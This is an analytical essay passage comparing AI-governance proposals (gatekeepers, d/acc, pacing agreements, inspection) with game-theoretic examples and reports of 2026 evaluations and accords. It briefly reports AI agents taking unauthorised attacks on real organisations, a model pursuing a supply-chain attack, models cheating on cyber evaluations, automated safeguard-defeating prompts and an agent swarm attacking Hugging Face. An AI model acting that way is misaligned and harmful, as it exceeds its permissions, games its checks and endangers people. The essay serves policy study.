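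Another reply is that defence makes prevention easier even when it cannot replace it. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt a catastrophe and the police stop 99% of them, leaving ten attempts. If each has a 50% chance of success, disaster within the year is practically certain. Defences that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the yearly risk to about 10%, but the risk over ten years would still be about 63%. Bostrom's argument is strongest when many people can keep trying like this, because good policing and good defence may both be necessary and still not be enough.

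The hypothesis does not identify which technologies are black balls, and it is a poor reason to neglect defences that work against ordinary threats. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He and Buterin disagree about what to do if the protective technologies are not enough. The only way to learn how likely that is in a particular field is to look at how its defences perform.

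### Software that attackers could not break

The best evidence for defence comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how it tested mathematically verified software on vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. In one attack they took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

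The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common kinds of mistake. They proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks and full knowledge of the new design, but could not break in remotely.

The next test was harder. Few organisations can replace all their software at once, so the researchers left an unverified camera program running on one of the quadcopter's computers. seL4, a small operating-system core that other researchers had proved correct, separated it from the critical software. This time the red team received full control of the unverified part. They destroyed the camera program in mid-flight but could not get out of their section of the computer or disturb the flight. The helicopter withstood attack equally well, and its safety pilot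 noticed no difference in how it handled.

Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* cites seL4 as an example of software that is mathematically provably secure and therefore "unhackable". Fisher and colleagues are more careful, since a proof applies only if its assumptions hold. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded attackers with physical access. One red team's failure in six weeks also does not show that no attacker could succeed.

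The greater obstacle has been the amount of work a proof takes. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, and the proof took another 11. Fisher and colleagues think people will probably never fully verify all software, so they recommend starting with components that protect everything around them. By turning to cybersecurity, ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce the work such proofs require. If it can, defenders could remove whole classes of flaws in advance instead of racing attackers to find them one at a time.

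### AI systems that attack networks

AI has also become much better at attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models with short hacking exercises and with simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

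OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step company-network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. At that point no model had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos completed Cooling Tower by mid-May and also completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

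Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, but even a 20% success rate is serious if an attacker can easily try again. At that rate, ten independent attempts that went unnoticed would give the attacker about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can reduce that chance by detecting early failures and cutting off access.

AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to vulnerable networks, so the tests measured what attackers could do and gave little information about what similar AI could do for defenders. The results therefore do not show that attack is beating defence. AISI also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so models can score well without skilled hacking. But the tests do show that long attacks no longer require a skilled person at every step, which moves attackers quickly down Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. Whether defenders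 are moving as fast depends on how many of them use equally good tools and install the repairs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* says that Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to critical industry partners. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. A partner with early access can find and fix flaws in its own systems before others can use the same model to look for them.

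A restriction by one company works only until a competitor releases something similar, as happened with GPT-5.5. People may also get around the safeguards on a model available only through its developer. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to produce prompts that defeat the safeguards of even the best-protected systems.

Trusted users can lose control of these models too. The Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own test, and AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). A restricted release therefore needs secure places to run the model as well as a list of approved users.

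### Biology and the limits of a trial

The main direct evidence on biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run in mid-2025 and published in February 2026. The trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

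Those percentages represent about four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

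This is good news about the AI models of mid-2025, because it suggests that people still needed practical skill that good answers could not replace. It is weaker evidence about experts, who already have that skill, and about the much more capable models of late 2026. It also doesn't show how much AI helps defenders, whose hardest tasks include manufacturing vaccines and installing air filters in millions of buildings. An attacker needs to make only one dangerous germ, so even a small improvement in the attacker's chances could matter if defenders build slowly.

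### Persuasion without a patch

AI's advantage over skilled humans is clearer in persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

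The donations are important evidence because people gave up something of value rather than just changing an answer on a questionnaire. Champion debaters are also rare and can each talk to only a few people at once, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI. But persuading someone to donate to charity is very different from persuading an official to betray her country, and people in an experiment know they are in one.

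Buterin hopes that a personal AI on each user's own device will help people resist manipulation. These results don't test that idea, because the comparison was between AI and human persuaders, not between people with and without an AI adviser. A useful experiment would give some participants an adviser and measure whether it protected them from false claims without making them reject true ones. Until someone shows that such an adviser works, information is the domain where d/acc has the least evidence for its central assumption.

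### Who should have the models

The proposals' sharpest practical disagreement is over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) summarises the usual positions, which are that users can adapt such models to their needs and collaborate more easily, but can also remove the safeguards.

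Buterin favours openness because he wants people to be able to defend themselves without a company's permission. A small hospital is unlikely to be on a developer's list of critical partners, but it can download an open model and use it to look for flaws in its own systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about similar tools partly supports this position, because a hospital that runs the same model as its attackers will tend to find the same flaws. The hospital still has to run the model before the attackers do and repair the flaws it finds.

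A gatekeeper, by contrast, has no effect on models that people run without one, so any regime that depends on gatekeepers must restrict who can obtain dangerous models or the computers that run them. Drexler's view falls between the two. He thinks it almost unavoidable that people will be able to create many different AI systems at each level of technology. In *Reframing superintelligence*, he welcomes this because the systems can check each other, but warns that without constraints some will be radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes.

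Developers might avoid part of the choice by releasing models that lack dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing texts on potentially dangerous biology from models' training data. The models did about as well as others on general tasks but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They still did poorly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge.

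Later evidence is less encouraging for specialised models. On 26 October 2026 AISI reported that the same kind of filtering was effective and selective in open models of proteins, but would not necessarily last if users trained the models further. An attacker who has the filtered-out texts could also show them to a general model. Filtering is a poor fit for cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need the same knowledge to find a flaw.

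For software, it may be more useful to ask how long defenders have before an open model can do what the best closed ones do now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

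Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a later open model, was still significantly weaker than the newest leading models in preliminary tests by AISI and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open model so far, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

The value of a few months' delay depends on how quickly defenders repair known flaws. Suppose organisations repair half of their remaining known flaws every three months. About 20% would remain after seven months, and about 40% after four. The shorter delay would therefore leave attackers twice as many flaws to exploit, even if the open models were no better than before. Faster repairs could make up for a shorter delay. If organisations halved the remaining flaws every month, only about 6% would be left after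 four months.

The delay protects defenders only when the attacker is an outsider who has to wait for an open model. In *AI 2027*, where the attacker is the leading company's own AI, the same four to seven months would give the attacker a head start. A government that lengthened the delay to protect hospitals from criminals would also increase the lead of the companies whose power Buterin wants to limit.

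## What each proposal assumes about agreement between rivals

All four proposals depend on some agreement between rivals, but they differ in who has to agree, on what and how soon. For example, a government that wants to give hospitals more time before open models catch up needs other governments and companies to cooperate, because a single early release would end the delay for everyone.

| Proposal | Who must agree | On what | By when |
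|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency architecture (2022) | Enough leading AI decision-makers to carry out the plan | One specification, and one system to act on it | Before anyone deploys an equally powerful AI without a gatekeeper |
| Safeguarded AI (2024) | The stakeholders in each application, and the leading developers | The specification, and a rule that nobody skips the gatekeeper | Before high-risk AI goes into use |
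| Comprehensive AI services | Nobody, for services to develop; the major powers, for a peaceful transition | Sharing the gains, and defensive security | Before one power has a decisive lead |
| ARCHES | Developers, governments and other stakeholders | Shared control, and limits on who may build prepotent AI | Before prepotent AI is possible |
| d/acc: defences | Enough funders to cover the cost | Which projects to pay for | Before attackers can use the same advances |
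| d/acc: pause | The states that make and buy AI chips | A lock in every industrial AI chip | Years before an emergency |

### A plan that rivals would choose

Dalrymple judges a plan by whether the people who would have to carry it out would want it. He looks for a strong Pareto improvement, meaning that every member of a coalition does better than they would without the plan. The coalition is roughly a weighted majority of the people who make the important decisions about AI, enough to put the plan into practice. Dalrymple uses their actual preferences, but assumes they are as well informed as they realistically could be.

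The members don't have to share any values. A company that wants profit and a state that wants security can support the same plan. The plan can also be somewhat slower or more expensive than unchecked AI, as long as the members still prefer it overall. Dalrymple is optimistic that rivals could negotiate such a plan once it was clear what it involved. He thinks any plan they didn't prefer to unchecked AI would need unrealistic political victories.

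Suppose the head of the leading AI company values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. She expects to win 60% of the time if there is no catastrophe, so a perfectly safe race would be worth 68 to her (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20). A gatekeeper plan offers her a share of the benefits worth 60 and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, which makes it worth 58.8. If she thinks the race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth only 47.6 and she should sign. If she puts the chance at 5%, racing is worth 64.6 and she should refuse. The two options are equal when she puts the chance at about 13.5%. A competitor with a 10% chance of winning should sign even if he thinks the race is perfectly safe, since it would be worth only 28 to him.

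So the company whose consent matters most is the hardest to persuade. If the true danger is 30% but its head believes it is 5%, the plan passes Dalrymple's test and she still refuses to sign. He assumes people are well informed, so the test leaves out the effort of convincing them, which may be most of the effort needed to reach agreement. The test also covers only people with power over AI, so a plan could pass it and leave everyone else worse off.

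Leaders who underestimate the danger or distrust one another could reject a plan that would benefit them all, so ARIA's later doubts about reaching consensus in time do not show that Dalrymple's criterion is wrong.

### More to share

Drexler gives rivals another reason to agree, which is that AI could increase the world's wealth so much that a larger share would hardly be worth fighting for. He calls futures in which almost everyone ends up much better off "Paretotopian."

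The argument works if people value each further gain in wealth less than the one before. Suppose two equally rich powers value every doubling of their wealth equally, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much to them as going from 500 to 1,000. If AI makes the world a thousand times richer and they keep equal shares, each gains about 10 doublings. A power that seized everything would gain about 11. If the loser of a fight would still have what it has today, fighting is worthwhile only for a side that is more than 91% sure of winning, even ignoring the damage from fighting. If AI merely doubled the world's wealth, sharing would bring one doubling and victory two, so fighting would be worthwhile with any better than even chance of winning.

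This is a good argument about wealth but a weaker one about security, because a country's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. If two rivals both become a thousand times richer, neither is safer from the other, and both can afford far more weapons. The powers would also have to promise, before the gains arrived, to share them, and whoever got ahead first could break the promise.

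In the talk version of *Reframing superintelligence*, someone asked Drexler whether the technology giants could be trusted to get alignment right. He replied that he worried more about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals. He also proposes AI that predicts people's approval. Negotiators could use it to find terms that few would oppose, but it could not make anyone keep to them.

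### Paying for defences

Most of Buterin's defences don't require rivals to agree. A city, for example, can filter its air whatever its neighbours do. But somebody has to pay for these defences, and in *d/acc* Buterin calls strong public-goods funding essential to his programme. By public goods he means projects that are valuable to very large groups of people but have no natural business model.

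For example, suppose an open vaccine design costs $50 million and is worth $2 million to each of 100 countries. No country would pay for it alone. If 40 countries contributed $1.25 million each, each of the 40 would gain, even if the other 60 paid nothing. This kind of agreement is much easier to keep than a pause, because a country that refuses to pay doesn't undo what the others have bought.

The funders still have to decide what to buy. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, which favors projects with many supporters. The method adds the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the total, and a common fund pays the difference between that figure and the donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives $100. In practice the common fund is limited, so projects receive proportionally less. Someone with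 a hundred convincing fake accounts could turn $100 into $10,000, so the method needs a reliable way to check that each donor is a different person.

Buterin takes seriously the criticism that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning. Quadratic funding helps by letting many donors choose what to fund, but it has tended to neglect projects the public never sees, such as a small piece of software that many larger programs depend on. This is a serious fault in a method for funding defences, because an attacker can do great damage through such software.

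People also struggle to judge value on a large scale. In a study Buterin cites, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. This is why the jurors in his deep funding scheme answer only narrow questions.

Buterin's emergency pause requires far more cooperation than his proposed defences do, because states would have to admit inspectors and let an international body stop their machines. Yet he writes in the same essay that the world is becoming less cooperative and that many powerful actors now pursue their own interests more openly. He sees some hope in the internet and global finance, which let people coordinate on a much larger scale than before. These may help volunteers raise money for vaccines, but they give armies little reason to accept foreign inspections of their data centres.

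### A race between two developers

ARCHES treats rivals' failure to agree, as seen in uncoordinated development and unsafe races, as a danger in itself. Critch's work on bargaining between parties with different beliefs helps them set the terms of a deal, but only once they have a reason to want one.

A simple game shows how a gatekeeper and better defences could each help to provide that reason. Two developers choose whether to restrain themselves or to race, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. These are the payoffs to one of them:

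| Its choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each rival scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 1 rather than 0 if the other races). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose developers can use a gatekeeper to safely deploy AI that they would otherwise have to hold back. This raises the value of joint restraint to 5. If a developer thinks its rival will choose restraint with probability *q*, it expects 5*q* from restraint and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better if *q* is above 1/2.

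Better defences help the developer who is left behind. If they raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5, restraint is worth 5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), and it beats racing once *q* is above 1/3. More generally, let *R* be the payoff from joint restraint, *T* from racing alone, *P* when both race and *S* from being left behind. If *R* is greater than *T* and *P* is greater than *S*, restraint pays when

*q* > (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

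In this game, the defences alone don't change a developer's best choice. If the payoff from joint restraint stays at 3, a developer does better by racing when its rival restrains, and also when its rival races, even with *S* raised to 0.5. The gatekeeper increases the reward for joint restraint, and the defences reduce the risk of trusting a rival, which is a good reason to combine Dalrymple's approach with Buterin's.

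But defences also protect developers who race. If better defences raised the payoff when both race from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would go back up to 1/2. For defence to encourage restraint, it has to help a developer who is left behind more than it helps developers when both race. A defence against a rival's hackers might do this, but a vaccine that protects everyone from the accidents of a race might not.

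Even with both improvements, restraint is not certain. Two developers who each expect the other to race will both race, proving each other right. Trust is harder with more developers, because a single racer may be enough to leave the others behind. If a developer has seven such rivals, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that all seven hold back is about 48%, which is below the threshold of 1/2 but above the threshold of 1/3. The payoffs are invented, and real developers would disagree about them.

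### Checking that others keep their word

In the game, a developer learns what its rival has done only when it is too late to respond. Inspection would change this. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a developer who secretly races, early enough for its rival to resume work, in which case both get 1. Racing against a rival who restrains is then worth 2.5 on average instead of 4, and being left behind is worth 0.5 instead of 0. Even with the original payoff of 3 for joint restraint, restraint is now the better choice if *q* is above 1/2. With an 80% chance of detection, the threshold falls to 1/8.

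Good verification could therefore help an agreement as much as the gatekeeper does, but false accusations can cancel the benefit. Suppose inspectors detect violations half the time, but in a quarter of cases they wrongly accuse one of two honest developers, the agreement collapses, and each developer gets 1. Joint restraint is then worth only 2.5 on average, no more than racing against a rival who restrains. However much a developer trusts its rival, restraint is no longer the better choice.

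Inspectors first need something they can measure. They can check a limit on the computing power used for training, but not a rule such as "do not go too fast". A limit on how much AI research is done by machines would need an agreed way of counting it. A rival would be unlikely to accept Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads, because the estimate relied on Anthropic's own models.

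Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Buterin mentions proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location. If 1% of a country's registered chips lacked the lock, a random check of 300 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But it would miss any chips the country had never registered. Inspectors would have to look for those in other ways, such as comparing factory output with the register or searching for unexplained electricity use.

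Counting chips does not show how people use them, since the same machines can run a permitted service and then a forbidden training experiment. Inspectors therefore need access to the companies. Developers will be reluctant to admit inspectors who might pass their methods to a competitor, and armies will be even more reluctant. The parties must also agree beforehand how to respond to violations. If the only response is to end the agreement, nobody will want to report a small violation.

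### The employees' letter

In 2026 the leaders of the top AI companies began to say publicly that they might need an agreement of this kind. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, soon counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

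The letter commits nobody to slow down. The signatories want governments to make a slowdown possible, and they accept that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls their position a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, though, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. If the signatories' companies would slow down together, they are in the more hopeful game, where joint restraint has a payoff of 5 and the obstacle is a lack of trust. The letter can't show which game they are in, because a company that meant to keep racing would also gain by persuading its rivals to stop.

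There is some evidence that a company can stop alone for a short time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training. But a company that has just lost control of its agents has reasons to stop that its competitors don't share.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment.

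Amodei's first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement they could reach with authoritarian ones, paying attention to how it could be verified.

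Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps, the only one that does not require anyone to slow down. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised similar access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

Some critics objected that a leading company should not set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race driven by commercial incentives makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies from new ones. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture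 $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a strong financial reason not to upset its client.

The cartel objection applies to any agreement among companies to hold back. Joint restraint can be more profitable than racing because AI becomes safer, or because competition weakens and prices rise. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason motivates the companies. A limit that holds every company at its current position also suits the leader much better than one that lets others catch up. The leader in the earlier example was hard to persuade because the plan offered her less than victory, but she would readily sign one that preserved her lead.

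This is a particular problem for the third step. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead in AI. Beijing is unlikely to see a plan with that aim as a Pareto improvement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

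In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. Buterin's condition that any limits apply equally to everyone would rule out combining that cooperation with the export controls.

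Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a December commentary, thezvi welcomes this but judges that the companies are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone can design a compulsory risk report that a determined company could not game. If he is right that companies that volunteered for inspection are holding back full access, states that distrust each other will probably find it even harder to grant.

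### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Its text, quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and a committee of the company's board oversees the results. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

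None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so all six companies could comply fully and keep racing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own, and rivals will find it hard to compare reports. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually make the results comparable.

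The accord did lead to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are easier to verify than a general promise to be careful, but they still rely on each company to correct itself.

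### Washington and Beijing

Companies in one country share a government that could make their promises binding. The United States and China have no such government above them, so they again face the dilemma of enforcement without a ruler. In September they agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

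Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described its aims before travelling to China in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Both sides could pursue these modest aims without giving up any advantage in the race. A working channel would be most useful in a scenario like Critch's Flash War, where a call between governments might expose a false alarm before anyone acted on it.

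Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their November meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It would be very difficult to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer press a button could not tell whether he had thought about the AI's recommendation or simply followed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

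An agreement to slow AI development would require much more of both governments. After the November meeting, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Buterin's pause would require the Trump administration, or a later one, to let an international body switch off American chips.
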